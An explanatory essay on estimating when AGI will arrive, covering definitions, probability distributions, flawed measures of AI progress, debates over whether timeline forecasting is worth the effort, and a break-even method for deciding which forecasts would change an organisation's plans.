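# Why estimating time to AGI matters for decisions even when progress measures are poor

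## AGI timelines and the difficulty of measuring progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. An AGI timeline is an estimate of when such AI will first exist. Governments, AI companies, research funders and universities make choices whose value depends on when AGI arrives. For example, a programme that takes eight years to train its first AI safety researchers may be an excellent investment if AGI is twenty years away, but will come too late if AGI is three years away.

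The evidence about when AGI will arrive is poor. Researchers follow AI progress through test scores, indices, staff surveys and sales figures, but nobody has a reliable way to use any of these to estimate how far away AGI is.

### AGI and transformative AI

Forecasters use "AGI" to mean several different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of advanced AI from the forecasting literature and from industry. (Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers directed and checked it.) One of the looser definitions covers any system that could do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. A stricter one requires systems to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning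 new skills. AI could meet the looser standard years before the stricter one, so a forecast of "AGI" means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change society drastically, whether or not it meets a definition of AGI. Holden Karnofsky, an early writer on AI forecasting, described it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning when the date is very uncertain, gives more concrete markers, such as AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. The essay prefers transformative AI to AGI as a threshold because most plans need to produce results before a change that large, which would probably disrupt any unfinished work.

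AGI has no precise threshold. A Forethought essay notes that an article in *Nature* has already argued that current frontier systems should count as AGI. The essay compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers inside the cloud cannot tell exactly when they entered it, but seeing it from below gave them good reason to bring rope. On this view, the concept of AGI is most useful for planning while AGI is still far off. It becomes less useful as AGI gets closer, when forecasters do better to specify a narrower event.

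### Timelines as probability distributions

Since nobody knows the date, a careful forecaster spreads probability over many possible dates. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster writes down these numbers, which are invented for illustration:

| By the end of | Probability that AGI exists |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2031 | 28% |
| 2036 | 50% |
| 2050 | 75% |
| 2070 | 90% |

The median of this distribution is 2036, so the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by the end of that year as to arrive later or never. The 10th percentile is 2028 and the 90th is 2070, which means the forecaster sees a 10% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2028 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2070 or never. Forecasters commonly use the 80% interval between these percentiles to state the range of dates they take seriously, and here it spans more than forty years.

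In the example, the median is 2036, but the chance that AGI arrives in that year is only about 4%, and the chance that it arrives by the end of 2031 is better than one in four. An organisation that planned only for 2036 would be unprepared for those early arrivals. If 2036 ended without AGI, that would not refute the forecast, which gave that outcome a probability of one half. A forecaster who had learned nothing else would then rescale the remaining 50% to 100%. Half of that remainder falls by 2050, so the median would move back fourteen years, to 2050, without any mistake in the original forecast.

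Real distributions have much the same lopsided shape, with a peak fairly soon and a long tail of late dates. Forethought's essay reproduces one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its most likely single year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He has since moved his forecasts earlier. The essay points out that an audience told "four years" would hear something like "between three and five years", which is a very different claim. Many people who heard of *AI 2027* similarly mistook an illustrative early scenario for a precise prediction.

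### What people use to measure progress

The most familiar measure of progress is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. Another measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known series of time horizons. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and at 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

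A capability index statistically combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the AI company Anthropic has its own version. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used Anthropic's version in November 2026 to estimate that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before.

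Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, and the usual way to estimate it is to ask them. Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model put theirs at around 12 on average. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

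Unlike test scores, revenue reflects what customers will pay for rather than what a test designer thought to include. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. He concedes that price can differ from value.

### Why AI has no common unit

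Some technologies have a natural unit of progress. Chip makers could count the transistors on a chip. Because transistors did the same basic job from one decade to the next, engineers could plot the counts on one line and express the distance to a target as a number of doublings. Rocket engineers can similarly track the cost of lifting a kilogram into orbit, and a satellite operator can work out the price at which a planned business becomes viable.

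AI capability has no common scale. Each benchmark has its own, and researchers replace it with a harder one when models get too good at it, so the scores do not form one continuous trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of a speech recognition test. Someone who looked at its scores in 2013 might have estimated the scores for 2015, but could not have foreseen from them that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

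Even within one benchmark, each percentage point does not represent the same amount of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his own forecasts and concluded that he had misread early scores. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% like a rise from 10% to 12%, but on the logarithmic curve that progress had followed, it was equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%.

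The computing power used to train a model can be measured in units, but as Sarma and colleagues observe, the amount of this input does not determine how capable the resulting system is.

Human working time comes closest to a common unit for measuring AI progress. To build its time horizons, METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from software chores of a few seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours, and ranked every task by how long it takes a skilled person. On this scale, GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% time horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) had one of about fifty minutes.

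An hour of one kind of work is not interchangeable with an hour of another, which makes progress hard to measure. Second Thoughts pointed out that in 2025 the same Claude model failed almost completely at visual puzzles that a person can often solve in a few minutes. Newer models have done far better on those puzzles, but different skills may keep improving at different speeds. The article compares this to Wright's law, which says that goods get cheaper as production grows. The law holds for both wind turbines and transistors, but turbines have fallen in price much more slowly.

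A more direct approach is to build a scale with AGI at the top. Sarma and colleagues describe an attempt by Dan Hendrycks and others, who divided general intelligence into ten domains taken from a theory of human cognition and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. These percentages depend on the choice of domains and don't show how much time remains, since there is no reason to expect the second half of the scale to take as long as the first.

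### Four recurring faults

The recurring faults in measures of progress toward AGI are saturation, errors in the tests, unrepresentative tasks, and uncertainty about how far a given score is from AGI.

A test is saturated when models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, close to the level of human experts, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, is also close to saturated. Todd forecast in August 2025 that AI would reach 97% on it in 2030, and the best score was already 94% by September 2026. A saturated test still shows that models have passed a certain level, but it can't measure how fast they are improving beyond it.

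Some tests have wrong official answers or automatic checkers that reject correct solutions. If the answer key is wrong on ten of a hundred questions, a flawless model scores 90, and a model that scores 95 has reproduced some of the mistakes. Even when the questions are sound, a score can be misleading if they were in the model's training data. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57% of the time, which raised the suspicion that it had seen the test. Surveys can be unreliable too. METR (2026) found that an Anthropic survey on model use offered little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

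The need to score thousands of answers cheaply leads to unrepresentative tasks. Test designers favour short, self-contained problems with clear success criteria, whereas much real work depends on context that is hard to write down and on dealing with other people. METR tried to quantify this for its own time-horizon tasks with a "messiness" scale that runs to 16. Its longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Progress may therefore be faster on tidy tasks than on the rest, and capability indices built from tidy tasks have the same bias.

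Even if someone fixed the other three problems, the distance between the score and AGI would remain unknown. A forecaster with a perfect test would still have to guess which score corresponds to AGI, because no one has observed it. Past guesses of this kind have been wrong. According to Second Thoughts, language models had beaten humans on a reading comprehension benchmark by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. Experts also disagree about what would follow from a given result. Some think that AI able to automate AI research would transform the economy, while others doubt it. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute largely to locate such disagreements, asking 8 AI forecasting specialists and 10 "superforecasters" (generalists with outstanding records of prediction) what they would expect in several hypothetical cases.

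### The current spread of forecasts

Given the quality of this evidence, forecasts unsurprisingly differ by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The expert panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave a median of 2050 for AGI, as Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The panel's definition requires AI to outdo the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Part of the gap comes from the different milestones, since a company could automate its own research before AI could do nearly everyone's job. Part may also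 come from timing, because the panel answered in the spring and Lifland and colleagues wrote in November. A large disagreement still remains, since Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

An organisation deciding whether to estimate a date for AGI will find that serious forecasters in this literature differ by more than twenty years, and it cannot tell from the available measures of progress which of them is right. It could reasonably suspect that any date it produced would be a guess that looked more precise than it was. Yet it still has to set budgets and train people, and some of those choices will turn out well only if AGI comes early, while others will turn out well only if it comes late.

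## The argument that organisations have to forecast, and the case against it

According to an argument more than a decade old, even an organisation that distrusts every published date for AGI can't avoid making a forecast, because whatever it does next will suit some dates better than others.

The argument begins with choices like the eight-year training programme for safety researchers, which is worthwhile only if AGI comes late enough. The organisation could instead hire people who already have most of the skills and put them to work this month, which would probably achieve less over twenty years but more over three. Waiting is also a choice whose value depends on the date, because postponing the programme by three years would mean that the first graduates appear in eleven years rather than eight. Which option is best depends on how likely early AGI is. If the organisation funds the programme,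 for example, it acts as if AGI within the next decade were fairly improbable. An organisation that declines to forecast therefore still relies on an assumption about timing, but because nobody has written it down, nobody can dispute it or notice when it stops being plausible.

### Where the argument came from

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made this argument in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", an essay about human-level AI and what might follow it. They warned that anyone with a gut feeling about when it would arrive was probably wrong, but they did not think uncertainty excused people from making a prediction. People have to decide whether to support work to reduce the risks from AI, and how that decision turns out depends partly on whether AI arrives soon.

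Muehlhauser returned to the question in *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), an essay for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He started from a recorded 2009 conversation in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, expected AI capable of improving itself within one to ten decades, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable. Preparation was urgent if Yudkowsky was right, but people could leave AI alone and work on other global problems if Aaronson was. Muehlhauser concluded that the date had a high value of information, meaning that people stood to gain a lot from learning more about it before deciding what to do.

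He then tried to describe what a person with almost no ability to predict AI could still reasonably believe. He thought nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. These limits are much weaker than a forecast, but the second implies a probability above 30% that AI arrives within a century. A policy that makes sense only if AI is thousands of years off is therefore a bad one.

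Three years later, Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, was investigating the risks of advanced AI. Muehlhauser, who had joined its staff, carried out a short study to inform that work, looking at when AI might be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. He wrote that people knew "very little" about the date. His own 70% confidence interval ran from 10 to 120 years, and he called even that unstable. The estimate helped in deciding whether to fund work on AI risk at all, because it gave serious weight to dates within the lifetimes of people then working on the problem, but it would have been almost no help in choosing between a five-year grant and a fifteen-year one. Open Philanthropy's staff later built much more elaborate models, Ajeya Cotra's in 2020 and Tom Davidson's in 2023, which according to Sarma and colleagues now influence expectations in research,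 industry and government.

### How much the argument proves

A choice between two options implies only that the probability of early AGI is above or below a break-even point, at which the options would be equally good. The argument therefore doesn't show that an organisation needs a median estimate or a full distribution. An organisation can fund the training programme, for example, without any view on whether AGI is likelier in 2045 than in 2060.

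The choice also doesn't show what anyone believes, since the programme may continue because it ran last year and nobody thought to stop it. In that case, the argument shows that the programme would be a mistake if AGI were near enough, and that somebody should be able to explain why they think it isn't.

Even when people choose deliberately, an outsider can't infer their forecast from the choice alone. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and still act differently, because they want different things, face different constraints or tolerate different amounts of risk. A government official may worry more about security, and a venture capitalist more about missing an investment. If one option is better for every plausible AGI arrival date, choosing it doesn't show when the decision-maker expects AGI.

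Above all, the argument does not show that more forecasting is worthwhile. If the programme would still be the better choice with early AGI twice as likely as the organisation now thinks, another six months of modelling would be unlikely to change the decision, however much it improved the forecast. The argument gives the organisation a reason to spend an afternoon writing down its assumptions and checking that they are defensible. Justifying a research team would also require showing that better evidence is obtainable, could change the choice and would improve it by enough to be worth what the evidence costs.

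### Decisions with a date inside them

Some organisations already make decisions that assume a date, and one of the clearest examples is an AI company's purchase of computing capacity. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Fortune (2026) reported in February, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei explained that a company has to reserve or build data centres one to two years before it uses them. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold each year, and it began 2026 at an annual rate of about $10 billion. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so in theory Anthropic could commit to buying $1 trillion of computing per year from the end of 2027.

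Amodei said he could not do this. If he bought that much and revenue turned out to be $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. The same would happen if growth came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, which would bring it to only $250 billion by the end of 2027. He applied the same reasoning to the arrival of a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI that does the work of a large population of outstanding experts. A company that bought enough capacity on the expectation that such AI would arrive in mid-2027 would go bankrupt, he said, if it arrived in mid-2028.

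Patel thought these cautious purchases did not fit Amodei's own forecast, which gave roughly even odds of getting such AI within one to three years. He argued that anyone who believed this should want far more computing power than Anthropic was buying. To him, the purchases looked compatible with the view that trillions of dollars of AI revenue were ten years away. Patel was using the argument about implied forecasts, since he inferred a date from Anthropic's spending and asked Amodei to defend it.

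Amodei's reply shows why the inference is difficult. He was fairly confident about the technology but less so about how soon customers would pay for it, and thought that large revenues might follow the AI by a year or two, or conceivably five. If Anthropic bought too little, it would have to turn some customers away, but if it bought far too much, it would cease to exist. A buyer in that position should buy less than its central forecast suggests. Anthropic's spending therefore depended on when it expected the revenue, rather than the AI, to arrive, and the risk of ruin mattered as much as that forecast.

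The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code covers large-scale risks from the most advanced models. A developer that signs must define tiers for these risks and describe the protections it would need at each tier. It must also estimate in writing when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other developers. The developer must explain its reasoning, including its assumptions and uncertainties.

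The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed that these obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. For those companies, the clause requires roughly what the argument about implied forecasts supports. They have to state and explain a forecast that their preparations depend on, but they don't have to name a year or forecast AGI. The forecast matters because protections take time to build. A developer that starts on stronger security only after a model has reached a higher tier may have to hold the model back or leave it poorly protected in the meantime.

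The tiers may also depend on a forecast of how fast models will improve. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers apply the risk tiers with safety margins. If a margin is meant to cover what a model might gain before its next test, a developer that tests every six months needs some idea of how much a model can change in that time.

It is less clear that the regulator can judge the answers. The same chairs said that the Commission's AI Office, which receives the developers' frameworks, had talented staff but too few of them, and that urgent deadlines took up their time. They said nobody there was assigned to watch the frontier of AI development, and urged the office to set up a foresight unit.

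The US Congress has ordered the Pentagon to study AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described a provision in the annual defence bill for a panel of senior leaders to examine the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI. The bill became law on 18 December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, summarises the final text, which required the secretary of defence to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet every quarter, assess where AI is heading and what adversaries are developing, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count it among the most notable of nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act. Congress evidently thought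 the Pentagon should look ahead, but the mandate is weaker evidence than Amodei's purchases, since no particular spending decision yet depends on the committee's findings.

### Whether timelines deserve the attention

Several people who work on AI policy and AI safety think their colleagues spend too much time on timelines. Most of them accept that the date of AGI matters but doubt that further work on estimating it will change what anyone does.

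One version of this view is that timeline research has already delivered most of its value. Early surveys and public statements by prominent researchers established AGI within this century as a serious possibility. A slightly better survey is unlikely to persuade people who are still unconvinced, and governments can act without unanimous agreement. Most of the useful actions are also the same across a reasonable range of dates. Whether AGI is ten years away or thirty, AI developers need better ways to assess risk, agreed norms about what to publish and regular contact with one another, and governments need competent staff. On this view, plans should differ greatly between AGI in one year and AGI in a hundred, but not between the dates that sensible people dispute. A smaller worry is that officials may take an organisation less seriously if it seems preoccupied with a date that nobody can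 know.

This argument is more persuasive about what to do than about how much to spend. Suppose a safety measure is useful only if AGI arrives within ten years. If the probability of that doubles, so does the measure's expected value, and a funder can justify paying up to twice as much for it. Timelines also affect spending outside AI. If AGI would make a technology obsolete, and the technology takes 30 years to have its effect, it loses more than half its expected value for a funder whose median estimate for AGI is 20 years away. Such calculations matter most to a large funder that must divide its money between AI and, say, protective equipment for pandemics.

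The range of serious forecasts has also changed since critics made this case in 2022. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier AI companies, now expect AGI within one to four years. The critics had already conceded that very short timelines would call for different plans, and forecasters now disagree about whether timelines are that short.

Critics also asked for historical cases in which people sensibly changed their plans because of timeline research, and its defenders have been slow to supply them. The organisational cases above don't quite meet this request. They show that the right decision can depend on a date, and that lawmakers and regulators want estimates, but none shows a better forecast leading to a better decision.

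#### The Collingridge dilemma

A further objection draws on David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. People can still change the course of a new technology, but they don't know enough about its effects. By the time they do, so much depends on the technology that changing it is hard. Collingridge recommended making reversible decisions and correcting them as people learn.

Forecasting may help with this dilemma by supplying some of the knowledge early, though a date alone supplies very little of it. Between 2020 and 2022, some people inside AI companies correctly expected language and image generation to improve a great deal. They still had to examine each system once it existed, because they could not have foreseen some of its risks, and to persuade outsiders who had ignored the earlier predictions. Better forecasts would have made only part of this work easier.

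The objection is right that someone could know when AGI will arrive without knowing what it will be like. But Collingridge's remedy also has limits. Some decisions can't be split into small steps. A company that has signed for a trillion dollars of computing can't undo the contract when growth slows, and a half-finished training programme has produced no researchers. Correcting course step by step also takes time. A government that takes three years to pass legislation can rely on this method only by assuming a timeline in which AI won't change too much in those three years.

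#### Knowing enough already

Some campaigners think the debate about dates has become a distraction. In their view, anyone paying attention has known for years that the risk of an AI catastrophe is too high and too close, so it is time to work on solutions. A good solution should not depend on small changes in a forecast, and a strategy that changes with every new model release is probably fragile. A campaign to pause the development of frontier AI, for example, would be worth running whether AGI was three years away or fifteen.

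They also argue that timelines do harm. People treat the median date as a deadline, as if nothing finished later would count, so they abandon projects that might peak in 2029 and spend scarce months looking for something quicker. The replacement is often worse, and may achieve less even over the same few years.

These campaigners describe a real mistake, but it comes from misreading forecasts. A project that first produces results at the median date has an even chance of doing so before AGI arrives, and a project that produces something every year has value well before its peak. Someone who looked at the whole distribution would abandon fewer projects than someone who had heard only the median.

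"Too close" is also a rough judgement about dates. People can't tell whether a plan is robust until they have compared how it would do if AGI arrived early and if it arrived late. A campaign for a pause may have the same aim in both cases but need different tactics. If the present US administration will make the crucial decisions, campaigners should concentrate on the people now in office, but if those decisions are a decade away, building broad public support may matter more.

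The two sides also disagree about whether forecasts persuade people. Defenders say detailed forecasts have made officials take AGI seriously when they would otherwise have focused on other problems. Campaigners answer that forecasts frighten newcomers and tempt everyone else to quibble about the numbers. Both sides base these claims mostly on their own impressions.

#### Alignment research

Some researchers in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, say that timelines barely affect their work. They argue that if one central problem has to be solved before AGI can be safe, they should start with it now, however many years remain until AGI.

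They take a similar view of some drastic strategies, such as buying up the world's AI chips to slow everyone else down. Chip makers would raise their prices within months and their output within about two years, so the plan could work only for a short time. It might be worth considering if AGI were less than five years away, but whether AGI was 30 or 100 years away would make no difference to the decision.

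The claim that timelines don't matter for alignment research is plausible for a researcher who has a single problem to solve. It applies less well to someone choosing between projects that would mature at different times. If AGI comes soon, developers will probably build it with methods like today's, which makes experiments on current models more valuable relative to general theory. The claim also doesn't apply to the people who fund researchers, train them or write policy, yet people easily generalise it to say that timelines don't matter for any decision. The chip example contradicts that broader claim, since the plan depends heavily on whether AGI is more or less than five years away.

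#### Too much detail

More moderate critics accept that organisations need timelines but see little value in exact ones. They argue that most plans would change little if the median estimate for AGI were 15 years away rather than 6. The difference between a 20% and a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within three years matters much more, because in so short a time an organisation would have to rely mostly on what it had already prepared.

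This seems right, and it fits the narrow conclusion of the original argument. A forecaster who can't say why a probability should be 40% rather than 50% can give a range. If the whole range lies on one side of the break-even point, the choice is clear without a more precise estimate.

### RAND's account of what forecasts are for

Sarma and colleagues consider a deeper objection, that the arrival of AGI is the wrong thing to forecast. AI is expert at some tasks and poor at others, so a system that outdoes people in 80% of domains might be near AGI or far from it, depending on the remaining 20%. Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn thought such disagreement typical of a field that has not settled on its basic ideas, and more data alone may not end it. Sarma and colleagues reply that AGI is still a coherent concept if it means expert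 performance at every task. They add that governments and companies need to know how fast AI is automating work, even if "AGI" is a poor label for the result.

They see two uses for AGI forecasts. The first is that some inputs help predict the near future. Growth in computing power follows from the economics of hardware, investors risk their own money on their expectations, and AI performance has improved fairly regularly with scale. Sarma and colleagues rate computing and investment trends as highly robust signals and predictions of specific years as weak ones. However, their ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they predict AGI.

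The second use is to organise preparation. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible and would have severe consequences. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat early AGI the same way, and to ask how to prepare for a range of futures instead of when AGI will arrive.

Planners still need probabilities, because they can imagine many more plausible disasters than they can prepare for. The same report advises governments to base security policy on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a government that prepares too late for a dangerous capability will lose far more than one that builds its testing facilities too early. Sarma and colleagues recognise that this reasoning could justify almost any amount of spending. Rules introduced too early also do harm, for example by favouring large companies over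 small ones and by discouraging research without anyone ever knowing what was lost. To weigh these harms against the danger of being late, a government needs at least a rough idea of how likely the short timelines are.

Sarma and colleagues also explain why decision-makers have often ignored forecasts. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance. They therefore recommend conditional forecasts, which would estimate how the timeline changes under different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements. Forecasts can also influence the timeline, because predictions of early AGI attract money and talent, which may bring it closer. Moore's law began as an observation about the growing number of transistors on a chip and became a target that the semiconductor industry planned around. An organisation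 should consider this effect when publishing its estimate, but it is no reason to avoid making one privately.

For some policies, Sarma and colleagues suggest responding to what AI has demonstrably done. Governments could tighten security when a model shows a dangerous capability, and expand support for workers when job losses appear in the statistics. This avoids the need to forecast a date only if the response is quick enough. As they point out, retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government has to start before the job losses appear.

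### Decisions that still need an estimate

The objections do show that many decisions can go ahead without a forecast. Whether AGI is three years away or thirty, an AI company should test its current models for dangerous capabilities, and a government that regulates AI needs staff who understand it. Such steps are inexpensive compared with their benefits and useful immediately.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend supporting domestic AI research and training whatever the timeline, because research programmes and a skilled workforce take years to develop. This is harder to accept, since that long lead time makes the value of the investment depend on when AGI arrives. They acknowledge elsewhere that many preparations would not mature in time under the shortest credible timelines. The investment might still be right, but the case for it depends on the date.

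An estimate matters when a commitment is hard to reverse and its benefits arrive within the range of dates that serious forecasters dispute. An eight-year training programme that starts at the end of 2026 produces its first graduates at the end of 2034, well after Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher and well before 2050, the median date for AGI given by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Whoever funds the programme is taking a position on that disagreement. A three-month project will finish before all but the very earliest dates, so its funder can mostly ignore the question. The estimate also matters for large purchases of computing, long research grants and laws that take years to put into practice. It matters for the protections that an AI developer will need at the next risk tier, too, if building them takes longer than the time the developer may have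 left.

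## Finding the date on which a decision turns

Before making any forecast, an organisation can work out which forecasts would change its decision. The calculation takes a few lines, and it often shows that one rough answer about the date is enough.

### The break-even test

Suppose an organisation has to choose between a slow plan and a quick plan, and the right choice depends on whether AGI arrives within four years. The slow plan takes more than four years to produce anything, so it is worth nothing if AGI arrives within that time and 100 if AGI arrives later or never. The quick plan is worth 40 either way. The units can be anything the organisation cares about, as long as they are the same for both plans.

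| | Event comes early | Event comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Slow plan | 0 | 100 |
| Quick plan | 40 | 40 |

The organisation doesn't know the date, so it can compare the plans by multiplying each value by the probability of getting it. With a 70% chance of "late", the slow plan has an expected value of 70, which is higher than the quick plan's 40. With a 30% chance, the slow plan's expected value is only 30, so the quick plan is better. The break-even probability of "late", at which the two plans are equally good, is 40%.

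The forecaster therefore only has to judge whether the probability of "late" is above or below 40%. Two forecasters who put it at 55% and 95% disagree a great deal, but both should recommend the slow plan. Neither has to name a year, because the slow plan is worth 100 whether a late event comes in six years or in sixty.

The same method works for any two options. Call the amount by which the slow plan does worse than the quick one in the early case the loss, and the amount by which it does better in the late case the gain. If *p* is the probability of "late", the expected advantage of the slow plan is *p* × gain − (1 − *p*) × loss. This is positive when

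*p* > loss ÷ (loss + gain).

In the example the loss is 40 and the gain is 60, so the break-even probability is 40 ÷ 100, or 40%.

The formula uses judgements about what the plans would achieve, not a forecast, and these judgements can matter as much as the date. If the quick plan were worth 70 instead of 40, the break-even probability would be 70%, and a forecaster who put "late" at 55% would have to recommend the quick plan. An organisation that has spent months on its timeline and an hour on valuing its options has probably spent too little time on the options.

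The formula also shows that picking the wrong plan loses little when the two plans are close in value, which is when the right choice is hardest to identify. If the evidence supports a 42% chance of "late" and the forecaster writes 38%, the organisation picks the quick plan, worth 40, over a slow plan worth 42, and loses 2. If the evidence supports 80% and the forecaster writes 20%, it loses 40.

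The four-year line in the example comes from the plans themselves. To find the equivalent date for a real decision, an organisation can ask, for each possible arrival year, which option it would choose if it were certain AGI would arrive then. The decision turns on the date at which its choice changes.

That date can be much later than people expect. Suppose that graduates of the eight-year training programme would together produce 10 units of useful research a year, that people hired now would produce 4, and that only research done before AGI counts. By the time the first graduates start work in year eight, the people hired now will have produced 32 units, and the graduates will need more than five years to catch up. The programme is therefore the better choice only if AGI is more than thirteen years away, and an organisation that used the eight-year graduation date instead could choose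 wrongly.

In this case the value of each option grows with every year before AGI, so two periods give only a first approximation. If the options come out close, the organisation should divide the future into more periods, estimate each option's value if AGI arrives in each period, and add up those values weighted by probability.

### Decisions that no plausible date would change

Sometimes one option is at least as good as the other no matter when the event comes. If the slow plan produced enough in its first years to be worth 45 even in the early case, it would beat the quick plan at every date, and the organisation could stop forecasting. The loss in the formula would then be negative, so there would be no break-even probability.

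More often, each option is better in some cases, but the break-even probability is more extreme than any serious forecaster would defend. If the quick plan were worth only 5, the slow plan would be better unless the chance of "early" exceeded 95%. The organisation can test for this by checking whether the most extreme forecasts it considers credible lead to different choices.

The running example fails that test. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. That makes the chance of AGI by 2039 roughly 20%, and the chance within four years lower still. The chance of "late" is therefore above 80%, and the slow plan is much better. But Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. If an organisation accepts their forecast and its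 slow plan would be useless after that, the chance of "late" is probably well below 40%, and the quick plan is better.

These forecasts concern different events, however. The organisation can't choose a plan until it has decided which event would make the slow plan worthless.

### How the milestone moves the date

The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several things people may mean by "timelines", including the time until AI has a particular capability, until it has some effect in the physical world, until people are no longer needed in AI research, and until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He thinks there are good reasons to care about all of them, and careful forecasters specify which one they mean.

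Some of the narrowest definitions come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It defines an "automated coder" as AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

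A series of surveys of AI researchers covers much broader milestones. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) was the third. In these surveys, "high-level machine intelligence" means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the fourth survey's organisers collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has separate questions on weak and full versions of general AI. Its medians below are from July 2026.

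| Milestone | What has to happen | Median | Forecast made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) | April 2026 |
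| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | AI passes a fixed set of capability tests | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| General AI (Metaculus) | AI passes a harder set, including robotics | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts survey) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | December 2024 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI on sale outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, who is better than about nine in ten colleagues, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
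| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts survey) | Machines could do every occupation | 2098 | December 2024 |

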